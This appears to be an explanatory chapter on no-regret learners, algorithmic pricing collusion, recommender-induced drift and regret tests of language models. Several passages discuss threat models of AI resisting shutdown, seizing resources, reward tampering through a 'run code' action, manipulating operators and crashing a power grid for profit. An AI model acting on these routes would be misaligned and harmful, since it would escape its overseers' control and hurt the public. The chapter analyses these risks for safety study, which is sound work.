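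A judge can run this test on any learner by repeating a lure or announcing it in advance. A learner that takes the free items and leaves on time has predicted the seller's behaviour, which Hedge can't do. That still wouldn't make it a planner, since it might predict prices without considering how its own bids affect them. The prisoner's dilemma diagnostic directly tests whether a learner considers the effects of its own actions.

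## What the learner can act on, and what harm it can do

Hedge can be exploited more than once by the same trick, and it doesn't account for how its bids affect later rounds. Whether these limitations make it safe depends largely on what it controls. A program that chooses among three bids for an advertising slot can waste its owner's money, but the same five lines of code could also set rents across a city or select which news stories people see.

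*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to make an algorithm more of an agent, especially in combination. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree but gives no scale, so the ratings below are judgements. The last column is for Drexler's example of a system that maximizes the flow of money into certain accounts.

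| Characteristic | Meaning | Three-bid program | Money-maximizing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so | Low, since it finds the best bid itself but has only three | High, since any source of money will do |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in | High, since nobody approves each bid | High |
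| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if someone built it to reach a measurable objective | Moderate, and rising as it learns | High |
| Long-term planning | How far it makes decisions that build on one another to reach a goal, or predicts far ahead | None, since its horizon is one round | Depends on the learner inside |

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the changes it can make with them. A person with locked-in syndrome cannot move and so has none, however intelligent they are.

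The two lists differ most over how much a system can change. Affordances cover this, while directness of impact is about whether a person mediates the system's effects on the world. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. Chan and colleagues call such robots autonomous but say they lack agency, although none of the four definitions mentions the range of a system's effects. By contrast, an AI adviser that can only send text to a head of government could have enormous effects, even though a person makes every decision.

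Bengio and colleagues consider a system dangerous only if it has goals, affordances and intelligence, so they think removing any one of the three would prevent most cases in which people lose control. The three-bid program has a goal in the limited sense described earlier, but it has few affordances and little intelligence, so it poses no such danger. This argument is only about loss of control, and a system with far less of all three might still overcharge customers.

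### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

Some goals that look harmless could justify drastic actions. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointing out, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible chess could be a reason to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized this point as instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of final goals would lead a system to pursue the same subgoals. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, a system can't cure a disease or win at chess once it is switched off, so either goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

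Drexler stresses that Bostrom's argument applies only to systems whose final goals "concern the future". The translation system described earlier doesn't meet this condition, however intelligent it is. Drexler adds that developers can train systems not to pursue subgoals that don't help with the task.

Hedge's update also doesn't credit an option for the later earnings it produces. Suppose the program can bid 6 cents and earn 4, or make the same bid and also pay 1 cent for an upgrade that adds 1 cent to its earnings in every later auction. Over 10,000 auctions, an early upgrade would bring in nearly 10,000 cents. But the program receives those earnings whichever option it chooses later, so they raise both options' scores equally, while the upgrade option falls behind by 1 cent per auction. With a learning rate of 0.05, the program buys about 14 upgrades by chance early on. After 92 auctions,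 it chooses the plain bid 99% of the time.

A fixed menu of actions provides a separate safeguard. If a system can only bid 3, 6 or 8 cents, it can't directly copy its code, buy a computer or disable its off switch, even if it's a brilliant planner with long-term goals. It could manipulate rivals through its bids and build up money in the advertiser's account, but it couldn't spend that money on itself. An inspector can check this by reading the menu, without working out what goals the system has.

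### When the menu includes "run code"

The single action "run code" covers everything a program could do. Hedge can't write code, so some other component, such as a language model, has to supply it. Hedge then learns how often to use what that component supplies.

Suppose the program can either bid 6 cents and earn 4, or run a script that knocks the rival out of the current auction, so that the program wins with a bid of 3 and earns 7. If the program learns what both options would earn, then after about 31 auctions it will run the script 99% of the time. Hedge needs no planning for this attack because the reward arrives at once, so the program would adopt the harmful script even though it did not adopt a harmless upgrade.

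Code could also change the reward itself. Bengio and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for a system gaining control of the mechanism that rewards it. If a script edited the reward file so that running the script appeared to earn 1,000 cents, Hedge would choose it almost every time after a single use.

A bandit learner would try such an option even with no evidence that it yields reward. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, Exp3 as described earlier makes about 370 uniformly random choices, so it tries each action about 37 times through these choices alone. If one of the actions can do irreversible damage, low long-run regret does not make the learner safe.

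The action "send a message" similarly widens what the learner can do, because people and other AI systems may act on what they read. Bengio and colleagues note that even a system confined to an isolated computer can influence its operators. They also warn against assuming that a system limited to internet access is severely restricted, since human hackers can achieve a great deal online and the leader of an organization could work entirely remotely.

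In Drexler's money example, a system driven by reinforcement learning has an open-ended set of actions and an open-ended reward. It can read from and write to the internet and use whatever other AI services exist at the time. If it holds a short position, a bet that pays off when a price falls, it could profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Because it can use other AI services, its actions could be complex even if the learner at its centre were simple.

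A deadline would remove only some of the danger. If the objective covered only today's inflow, the system would gain nothing from surviving past midnight, but attacking the power grid this afternoon could still help it meet that objective. This is a good reason to limit a task's scope as well as its duration, as Drexler insists.

Hedge could also take part in long-term plans if each action on its menu were a complete month-long trading strategy. It would still look only one round ahead, but that round would last a month, and the strategies themselves could involve planning. Hedge's theorem covers only the choice among the actions on the menu, so when the menu is this open, most of the safety case has to rest on whatever writes the code, messages or strategies.

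### Prices that algorithms learn to keep high

A learner with only a few available actions can still do a lot of harm if each choice affects many people. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. They describe harms like this as systemic and delayed, because each decision may look minor while the total effect is large and hard to reverse.

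The best-known experiment on pricing comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated a market with two sellers, each using Q-learning to choose among 15 prices. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it could face 225 situations and kept 3,375 values. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning a profit of $\pi$ and reaching situation $s'$, it updated the corresponding value by

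$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$, set to 0.95, is the weight on later profit. Line 5 of Hedge has a counterpart to $\pi$ but nothing like the last term, which counts the value of the next situation toward the present choice.

The programs started out choosing prices at random and gradually experimented less. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Calvano and colleagues measured their extra profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, the average was between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

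They then tested what kept prices high by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, the other program responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it.

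These prices depended on looking ahead. When the researchers lowered $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%, and as much as 12% could have come from rounding to the available prices. When $\delta$ was even lower, the extra profit rose slightly, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. The experiment shows that collusion can arise without instructions or an explicit model of the rival, but it isn't evidence that a myopic learner would collude in this way.

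It is also unclear how often this would happen in a real market. At the midpoint of the range of settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 590 days if prices change every minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. Carissimo and colleagues found that firms that each choose their own algorithm settings mostly end up near competitive prices. But the collusion survived differences in costs and random changes in demand. Hartline also reports that a 2024 study found similar behaviour in pricing programs built from large language models.

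### High prices without foresight

A learner with a horizon of one round can also end up charging high prices without threats, depending on its rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, two sellers compete for a customer who buys from the cheaper one. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other draws its price each round from a fixed probability distribution.

Suppose the product costs nothing to make, the customer will pay up to $1, and prices are in whole cents. In ordinary competition, each seller keeps undercutting the other until the price is no more than 2 cents. Now suppose the rival charges 30 cents in a random 60% of rounds and $1 in the rest. The learner could charge 29 cents, win every sale and earn 29 cents per round. If it charges 99 cents, it wins only 40% of sales but earns 39.6 cents per round, so a no-regret learner ends up charging close to 99 cents. The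 rival earns 18 cents per round, and the customer pays an average of 57.6 cents.

The rival can do better with a finer mixture. Measure prices in dollars, and let the rival's price be above $p$ with probability $c/p$, for any $p$ from $c$ up to 1. The learner then earns about $c$ at every price in this range. With a small adjustment to the mixture, it will prefer to charge nearly 1, and the rival earns

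$$\int_c^1 p \cdot \frac{c}{p^2}\,dp = c\,\ln\frac{1}{c}.$$

This is largest at $c = 1/e$, where each seller earns about 37 cents and the customer pays about 74 cents. That price matches the paper's numerical evidence that prices can reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. The fraction the paper proves for no-regret learners in general is much smaller.

The paper proves that the average price will be a substantial fraction of the monopoly price if the rival earns at least as much as a suitable random mixture would, so the rival doesn't need to find the best mixture. The learner shares in the profits, so its owner has little reason to replace it.

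Prices become competitive if both sellers use Hedge or another mean-based no-regret learner, but low regret alone doesn't guarantee this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) gives an example in which both sellers have vanishing external regret and still charge high prices.

Suppose, for example, that both sellers charge 10 cents in 91% of rounds and $1 in the other 9%, always switching together, and split the sales. Each earns about 9.05 cents per round. A seller that always charged 9 cents would earn 9 cents, and one that always charged 99 cents would earn about 8.9. No fixed price does better than their current pricing, so neither has any external regret. The average price is about 18 cents, at least nine times the competitive level.

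Swap regret detects the problem. When a seller charged $1, it could have charged 99 cents and taken the whole sale, and when it charged 10 cents, it could have charged 9 cents. These two changes would add about 8 cents per round.

### The law and a proposed audit

Hartline notes that the current legal theory of collusion focuses on explicit agreements. Firms that reach the same high prices without an agreement generally act legally. Inspecting the source code of Calvano and colleagues' programs wouldn't reveal an intention to collude, because the programs learned to punish price cuts through trial and error. A ban on algorithms that make threats would also not cover the seller with a fixed mixture of prices.

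Hartline describes an audit in which a regulator would collect a seller's price data and check whether the seller's swap regret goes to zero, which avoids questions of intent. Sellers could keep their code secret and use private information about demand, and any seller could comply without help from its rivals. Since the regulator may not know a seller's costs, the test assumes the cost that makes the seller's regret lowest.

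In the example with the fixed mixture, the learner would pass the audit. The rival earned 18 cents per round but would have earned 98 by always charging 98 cents. Even under the most favourable assumption about its costs, its swap regret would be about 41 cents per round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* argues that the audit would catch sellers like the rival, and that prices can't stay high if both sellers pass.

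The audit could need a great deal of data. Hartline gives a bound for a test that passes sellers with regret up to $\bar r$ and fails those with more than $2\bar r$. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of rounds is

$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\underline{\alpha}\,\bar r}\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ is the highest price and $\underline{\alpha}$ is the smallest probability with which the seller tries any price. With 15 prices, a minimum probability of 1% and a regret limit of 5% of the highest price, this is 900 million rounds. A seller that changed its price every minute would need about 1,700 years to produce that much data. The formula is only an upper bound, and later work relaxes some of its assumptions, but the test looks more practical for markets with very frequent sales than for apartment rents.

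### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender can improve its click predictions by learning what users like or by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

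Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that affects what a system learns. An incentive to change users exists if changing them would raise the system's accuracy. It stays "hidden" if the system learns as though it weren't there, as a myopic learner usually would. In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now but makes the other number perfectly predictable later. Programs almost never learned to make this trade under ordinary training, but they often did under the selection among parallel copies described earlier.

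They then simulated a news service. In each step, the simulation picked a user, the recommender chose which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicked on something. Users always became more interested in the topic shown at the top. They used the service more often if they liked the article and less often if they didn't. The recommender was a small neural network, and the researchers judged it by how accurately it predicted clicks. They ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with selection among 20 copies every 10 steps.

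With selection, accuracy improved faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At the same accuracy, selection produced larger changes than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and smaller changes below it. This suggests that a system has to be fairly capable to benefit from changing its users. However, this was a toy model, and Krueger and colleagues built the effects on users into it. It shows what selection can add to such effects, but not how large they are on a real news site.

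Users' interests also changed under ordinary training, and Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour. Suppose a reader has a 51% chance of clicking on a sports story and a 49% chance of clicking on a political one. Each story shown raises the chance of a click on its topic by 0.1 percentage points and lowers the chance for the other topic by the same amount, within limits of 90% and 10%. A Hedge program with a learning rate of 0.05 chooses the topic each round, then learns both click rates. If it follows its average behaviour, the chances reach 90% for sports and 10% for politics after about 760 rounds. The program gives no weight to changing the reader, but its small initial preference for sports makes the reader more likely to click on sports, which strengthens the preference.

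A longer horizon would give a recommender an incentive to bring about such changes. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning. They also cited several papers arguing that systems with long horizons have an incentive to manipulate users' preferences and beliefs. Switching back to a myopic learner would remove the incentive, but the sports example shows that users could still drift, so someone would have to measure the drift directly.

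### Which features go with which harms

| Harm | What it required | What it did not require | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prices kept up by punishment | Control of prices, a memory of recent prices and weight on later profit | Instructions to collude or an explicit model of the rival | Simulations by Calvano and colleagues |
| High prices against a rival with a fixed mixture | Control of prices, low regret and a suitable rival | Threats or a horizon beyond one round | Proofs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* |
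| Drift in users' interests | Recommendations that influence users | Any learned incentive to change them | Built into the simulation by Krueger and colleagues |
| Faster and larger drift | Selection for accuracy among many copies, and fairly high accuracy | A change in the objective | Simulations by Krueger and colleagues |
| Seizing resources or resisting shutdown | Goals about the future, wide affordances and intelligence | Malice | Arguments by Drexler and Bengio and colleagues |

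Every system in the table has a direct impact in some form, since each acts without a person approving each choice. Long-term planning is necessary for some harms and irrelevant to others. The second row shows why a low-regret guarantee isn't a safety guarantee, since low regret is part of the reason that prices are high there.

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They insist that calling a system an agent doesn't shift responsibility away from people. That use of the word is sensible, but once a system's features are listed, calling it an agent does little to help predict harm. The learner that charges 99 cents has no foresight, and many people would hesitate to call it an agent. A rule that applied only to agents might therefore exclude it, although its customers pay far more than the competitive price.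 The same rule would cover the self-driving cars that Drexler considers useful.

The best case for keeping the label "agent" is that it can serve as shorthand for features that are much more dangerous together, such as a long horizon and a menu of actions that includes "run code". A long horizon matters little if the menu has only three bids. But the label doesn't indicate which feature to remove. A list of the features might show that deleting "run code" from the menu would be enough.

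## Measuring regret in language models

Hedge, Exp3 and Q-learning each follow an explicit update rule, but a language model can play the same repeated games without one. A program writes the rules of the game and the results so far into the model's prompt, and the model outputs its next action. The program then adds the new result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model's weights never change, so whatever it learns during the game comes from the text in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

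The program that extends the prompt does the job of line 5 of Hedge, and the network does the job of lines 2 and 3. The record is plain text that anyone can inspect. The network computes an action from that record using billions of weights, and nobody knows how to derive a regret bound from them. Testers therefore have to measure regret by running the game many times.

### Setting up a test

The tester first picks a game with either full or bandit feedback. The rewards may come from a fixed distribution, drift over time or depend on an opponent. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) notes that the source of the rewards determines which guarantees a learner can have.

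In a bandit with fixed reward distributions, researchers usually count regret in average rewards instead of actual ones. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on getting language models to explore, uses this standard measure, which equals

$$\sum_{a} \left(\mu^* - \mu_a\right)\,\mathbb{E}\left[N_T(a)\right].$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best action, $\mu_a$ is the mean reward of action $a$, and $\mathbb{E}[N_T(a)]$ is the average number of times the learner chooses $a$ in $T$ rounds. If the best action gives 1 point 60% of the time and the others do so 40% of the time, every wrong choice adds 0.2 points to the regret, even when it earns a point.

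The tester also chooses how to present the history. A raw history lists every round in order. It gets longer each round, so the total text the model reads grows with the square of the number of rounds. A summary gives only each action's average or total, so it is shorter but loses the order.

Finally, the tester needs some known algorithms for comparison:

- Hedge picks at random, favouring actions with higher totals.
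- Upper confidence bound (UCB) picks the action with the highest average reward plus a bonus, $\alpha\sqrt{\log t / N_t(a)}$, which is large if the number of tries $N_t(a)$ is small.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each action's mean reward, draws one value from each and picks the action with the highest draw. As *Ballad* (2026) explains, actions with wide distributions get explored because their draws are sometimes very high.
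- Greedy picks the action with the best average so far, and is there as an example of failure.

UCB is deterministic, so an opponent who knows its rule can ruin it. Against opponents, Hedge is the better standard.

### Telling slow growth from fast growth

No finite run can prove that average regret will go to zero, so *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two statistical checks. One counts how often regret per round fell from one round to the next. A run of 25 rounds has 24 comparisons, and if each were a coin toss, 18 or more falls would occur only about 1.1% of the time. The other fits the curve $R_t = C\,t^{\beta}$ to total regret after $t$ rounds. An exponent $\beta$ of 0.5 matches the square-root growth of Hedge's bound, while an exponent of 1 means that regret grows by the same amount every round.

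A bad learner can pass both checks. Suppose losses range from 0 to 10, and a learner loses 6 points more than the best action in the first round and 1 point more in every later round. Its regret after $t$ rounds is $t + 5$, so it keeps falling further behind the best action. But its regret per round is $1 + 5/t$, which falls every round, a perfect result on the first check. The fitted exponent is about 0.55 over 25 rounds and still only about 0.90 over 500.

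The size of the regret is more informative if the run is long. With two actions and this range of losses, the bad learner's regret after 25 rounds is 30 points, barely over Hedge's bound of about 29. After 500 rounds, its regret is 505, while the bound is about 132.

### GPT-4 against changing costs

Park and colleagues applied their checks to models from 2023 and 2024. The prompt listed the loss from each of two actions in every earlier round, and the model had to give probabilities for its next choice. The prompt didn't mention regret or suggest a method. The losses were random draws from one of two distributions, or followed a straight line or a wave. The table gives the fitted exponents over 25 rounds.

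| Costs | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian random | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Linear trend | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Wave | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 clearly did better than the others, though the learner that never stops losing would also get an exponent of 0.55. Better evidence of GPT-4's performance is that its regret was sometimes lower than that of a tuned version of Hedge on the same costs. In their written reasoning, the models tended to compare totals or averages and to randomize, which is roughly what Hedge does. In a 500-round test where the prompt gave only each action's total cost, GPT-4o's exponents for the two kinds of random costs were 0.85 and 0.86, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for Hedge.

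Park and colleagues also had copies of a model play repeated games against each other. They used six well-known two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and 50 random games each for three and four players. GPT-4's exponents were 0.63, 0.69 and 0.80, and its regret was often lower than that of the standard algorithms.

They then looked for cases where the models fail. On alternating losses, like those that defeated the rule of always playing the current leader, GPT-4 detected the pattern and did better than either fixed action, so its regret was negative. Hedge can't do this. But when the researchers added noise, GPT-4 did badly. In each round, one action had a loss between 9 and 10 and the other had a loss that shrank over the game, and the two actions swapped roles every round. GPT-4's regret grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Regret can't keep growing that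 fast, because no learner can lose more than 10 points per round, but it means that GPT-4 was getting worse as the game went on.

The hardest opponent used the model's probabilities each round to assign a loss of 10 points to the action with the higher probability and zero to the other. A model that always gives the likelier action a probability of 80% loses an average of 8 points per round, or 200 over 25 rounds. The two actions' losses total 250, so the better action's loss is at most 125 and the model's regret is at least 75. A learner that stays close to 50% loses only a little over 5 points per round. Against this opponent, GPT-4's exponent was 1.13 and GPT-4 Turbo's was 1.08.

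A no-regret learner must have low regret on every possible sequence, so these failures are strong evidence that neither model was one. Low regret on random sequences could not have shown that either model was. The first statistical check is little help in such hard cases, because Hedge failed it against the same opponent (p = 0.42) despite having a proven no-regret guarantee.

### Why predicting text might lead to low regret

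Park and colleagues suggest one way that training on text could produce low regret. In their example, each action has a fixed but hidden loss. The training text reports several noisy observations of these losses, then names the action with the lowest loss. A model that has learned to predict such text perfectly will name each action with the probability that it has the lowest loss, given the observations.

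A simple case shows where this leads. Suppose the hidden costs and the noise both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. After $t$ observations that add up to $L(a)$, the best estimate of action $a$'s cost is $L(a)/(t+1)$, with a remaining variance of $1/(t+1)$. Naming actions with the right probabilities amounts to drawing a cost for each action from its distribution and naming the lowest. Multiplying every draw by $t+1$ doesn't change which is lowest, so the model picks

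$$\arg\min_a \left[\,L(a) + \sqrt{t+1}\;\xi_a\right],$$

where each $\xi_a$ is fresh random noise with variance 1. If one of two actions is 10 points cheaper after 99 observations, the model picks it about 76% of the time. This rule is a known no-regret algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to every total and picks the leader. Its guarantee also covers sequences quite unlike the training text.

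Park and colleagues call their explanation highly hypothetical because the companies haven't published how they trained these models. They also fitted a noisy rule of this kind to GPT-4's choices, and it reproduced GPT-4's average regret well on test cases. But they estimated the noise separately for each round, which makes a good fit easier to get. With suitable noise, the rule would also have kept regret low against the opponent that punished the favourite, so GPT-4 can't have been following it there.

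### Exploration in simple bandits

Bandit problems, unlike problems with full feedback, require a model to explore. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on them in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* In the main test, the model chose among five buttons. One gave 1 point with probability 0.6, and each of the others did so with probability 0.4. The researchers used 32 prompt designs, made by combining five yes-or-no choices about such things as the story, how the history was presented and whether the model could reason before answering.

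With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 either found the best button early and stayed with it, or stopped pressing it after a few tries and never went back. The second outcome, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure, occurred in more than 60% of the 500-round runs. The model then loses 0.2 points in every later round, and a longer run doesn't help because the model learns nothing more about a button it no longer presses. When GPT-4 had to state probabilities instead of naming a button, it made the opposite mistake and kept spreading its choices almost evenly.

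The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and each button's average reward. In 3% of 40 runs, each 200 rounds long, it never pressed the best button in the second half, which is close to UCB's rate of 2%. The rate was 12% when GPT-4 saw a raw history instead of the summary.

In the successful set-up, an ordinary program calculated the averages, so the learner was the model and that program together. Krishnamurthy and colleagues worry that in more complex problems nobody will know what to put in the summary. Park and colleagues found that a summary does harm in a case where the losses alternated for a while and then always favoured one action. GPT-4 did very well with the raw history and much worse with totals, since the totals hid the pattern.

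In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) extended the bandit tests to 16 tasks with up to 20 options and 1,000 rounds. They compared every pair of set-ups and credited a set-up with a win when its total reward was significantly higher.

| Learner | Win rate with raw history | Win rate with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.7% | 34.8% |
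| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.5% | 60.0% |

UCB's win rate was 90.6%. On tasks with yes-or-no rewards, UCB had picked the best option 32.7% of the time after 100 rounds and 65.0% after 1,000. Gemini 1.5 Flash with a summary hardly improved with experience, going from 9.3% to 10.7% over the same rounds. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that similar models did learn to classify text from rewards. They needed a fairly high level of randomness and learned best when the prompt left out the unrewarded attempts.

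In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined what goes wrong by having three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model choose among up to 20 options over 50 rounds. The largest version tried only about 65% of the options when it had 10, and about 45% when it had 20. It usually settled on the best option it had seen within the first 10 rounds. The smallest version instead tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the prompt, even if its reward was low.

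In another of their tests, the largest model had to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate its values and act on them. It identified the action with the highest value 87% of the time. In those cases, it took that action only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it took the best of the actions it had already tried. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it follows. Schmied and colleagues also found that the model nearly matched UCB if a program made it try every action once at the start, so Gemma 2 could use information well enough but didn't gather it.

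### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models can write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that this reasoning raised their deliberate exploration to the human level when the reward distributions stayed the same, but not when they changed over time.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured how well people and models collect evidence separately from how well they draw conclusions from it. One of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player could press buttons between 2 and 15 times and then had to name the 90% button. People succeeded in about 61% of games, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini, while the optimal strategy would succeed in 67.8%. In eight models, longer reasoning cut the losses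 from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the losses from poor choice of evidence by only 3.0. Every model chose evidence less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one.

The button presses carried no reward, so this experiment didn't measure regret. The best policy, pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be the odd one out, was also unusual. Without longer reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. The models weren't repeating Gemma's mistake of settling too early.

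In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured regret while varying the names of the options. The three options gave average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points. The table gives regret as a share of the worst possible regret, for tests in which the model recommended clothes and the rewards had no noise. Neutral names were random strings. Ordinal names were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and in the misleading version the worst option was called "Highest".

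| Learner | Neutral names | Helpful ordinal names | Misleading ordinal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With neutral names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. OLMo hardly explored, and its regret was close to the 0.50 that a learner would average by picking one option at random and never switching. With misleading names, OLMo chose the worst option every time. The ordinal names didn't mislead Gemini much, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the names gave misleading hints about which clothes would suit the user.

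Subtracting 100 from every reward, which made the three options worth −25, −50 and −75, also changed the models' behaviour. They explored much more, unless they had already been trying everything. Hedge would have behaved exactly as before, since only the differences between its scores matter. Predicting a language model's choices therefore requires knowing the wording and the scale of the rewards as well as the game. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and used fairly small models, so their figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

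A language model may also be the wrong tool for a bandit problem. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with numerical methods that first turn any text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. On problems such as sorting bank customers' complaints, the numerical methods were at least as accurate, at a fraction of the cost. On a simple numerical reward, a version of UCB called LinUCB beat all the language-model methods. The language models did better when the reward depended on the meaning of a text. In one such test, LinUCB had a total regret of 10.2, while a method that used the language model only to predict rewards had 2.6. The paper proposes a diagnostic that uses the geometry of the options' embeddings to decide in advance whether a language model is worth its cost.

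### Reasoning agents in repeated games

Repeated games can reveal a model's horizon, unlike bandits, where an action doesn't affect later rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) considers agents that update their beliefs about their opponents' strategies by Bayes' rule. Each agent draws one opponent strategy at random according to its beliefs and plays the best long-run plan against it. If the initial beliefs give some weight to the opponents' actual strategies, then under further conditions play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem excludes games like rock, paper, scissors, where no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium.

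Kang proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the opponent's next move and respond to it. These agents reach a single-round equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect. Kang then had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in five games, and the results matched the theory. When prompted to predict one step ahead, the model could reach single-round equilibria but generally couldn't sustain outcomes that depend on future rewards. It could sustain them when a procedure made it guess the opponent's whole strategy and compare long-run plans. The weights were the same in both cases, so a language model's horizon can depend on the procedure around it, and anyone judging the system has to count that procedure as part of it.

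External regret is a misleading score for such a planner. In the earlier example, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat had high external regret but no policy regret. A tester who measured only external regret would therefore conclude that a cooperating model had failed to learn.

### Ways to get a misleading result

Short runs can make language models look better than UCB. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 100-round tests, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, at 0.63 against 0.55 on a scale where always pressing the best button scores 1. Lucky runs kept the median high, but in half of its runs GPT-4 never pressed the best button after round 50. Schmied and colleagues' larger models also had less regret than UCB with 20 options, because UCB spent 20 of the 50 rounds trying each option once. They acknowledge that this was an effect of the short run.

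**Easy gaps.** Greedy can succeed by luck if the actions differ enough. Suppose there are two actions, which pay 1 point with probabilities $0.5 + \Delta/2$ and $0.5 - \Delta/2$. If the first try of the better action pays and the first try of the other doesn't, Greedy stays with the better one for good. This happens with probability

$$\left(\frac{1+\Delta}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is 36% for a gap of 0.2, 64% for a gap of 0.6 and 100% for a gap of 1. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention a study from the same period that used two actions and a gap of 0.6. In rewards without noise, like those in the table of misleading names, a single try of each option is enough to find the best.

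The prisoner's dilemma and the alternating costs appear in many textbooks, so a model's training data may include the right answers. GPT-4 did well on the textbook sequence and badly on the noisy one. Memorization could explain this, but so could a real ability to spot simple patterns. A tester can distinguish these explanations by drawing random payoffs, giving the actions neutral names and shifting the reward scale.

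A language model sometimes names an action that doesn't exist. When this happened, Schmied and colleagues' program played a random action, which adds exploration that the model didn't choose. *DORA Explorer* points out that ordinary bandit algorithms don't have this problem, since they don't express their choices in words. Testers should report how often a model names an action that doesn't exist.

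**Known algorithms.** A model that can run code could write Hedge in five lines and copy the program's choices. Its regret would then stay within Hedge's bound however long the test lasted. The model would deserve credit for recognizing the problem and picking a suitable method, but the measurement would describe Hedge and wouldn't predict what the model does without a code tool or on a problem that is harder to recognize. The model also wouldn't be limited to Hedge's horizon of one round, because it could stop running the program as soon as it noticed that its opponent was reacting. A tester can read the log of the model's code, repeat the test without the tool, and then run the prisoner's dilemma diagnostic to check whether the system has a longer horizon than its low regret suggests.

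## Building low regret into language models

Most of the models in those tests had not been trained to play repeated games, so any low regret was a by-product of learning to predict text. Researchers have since tried to produce it deliberately by training networks to reduce their own regret, fine-tuning language models on their best runs, and changing how a program uses a model's predictions while leaving the model almost unchanged.

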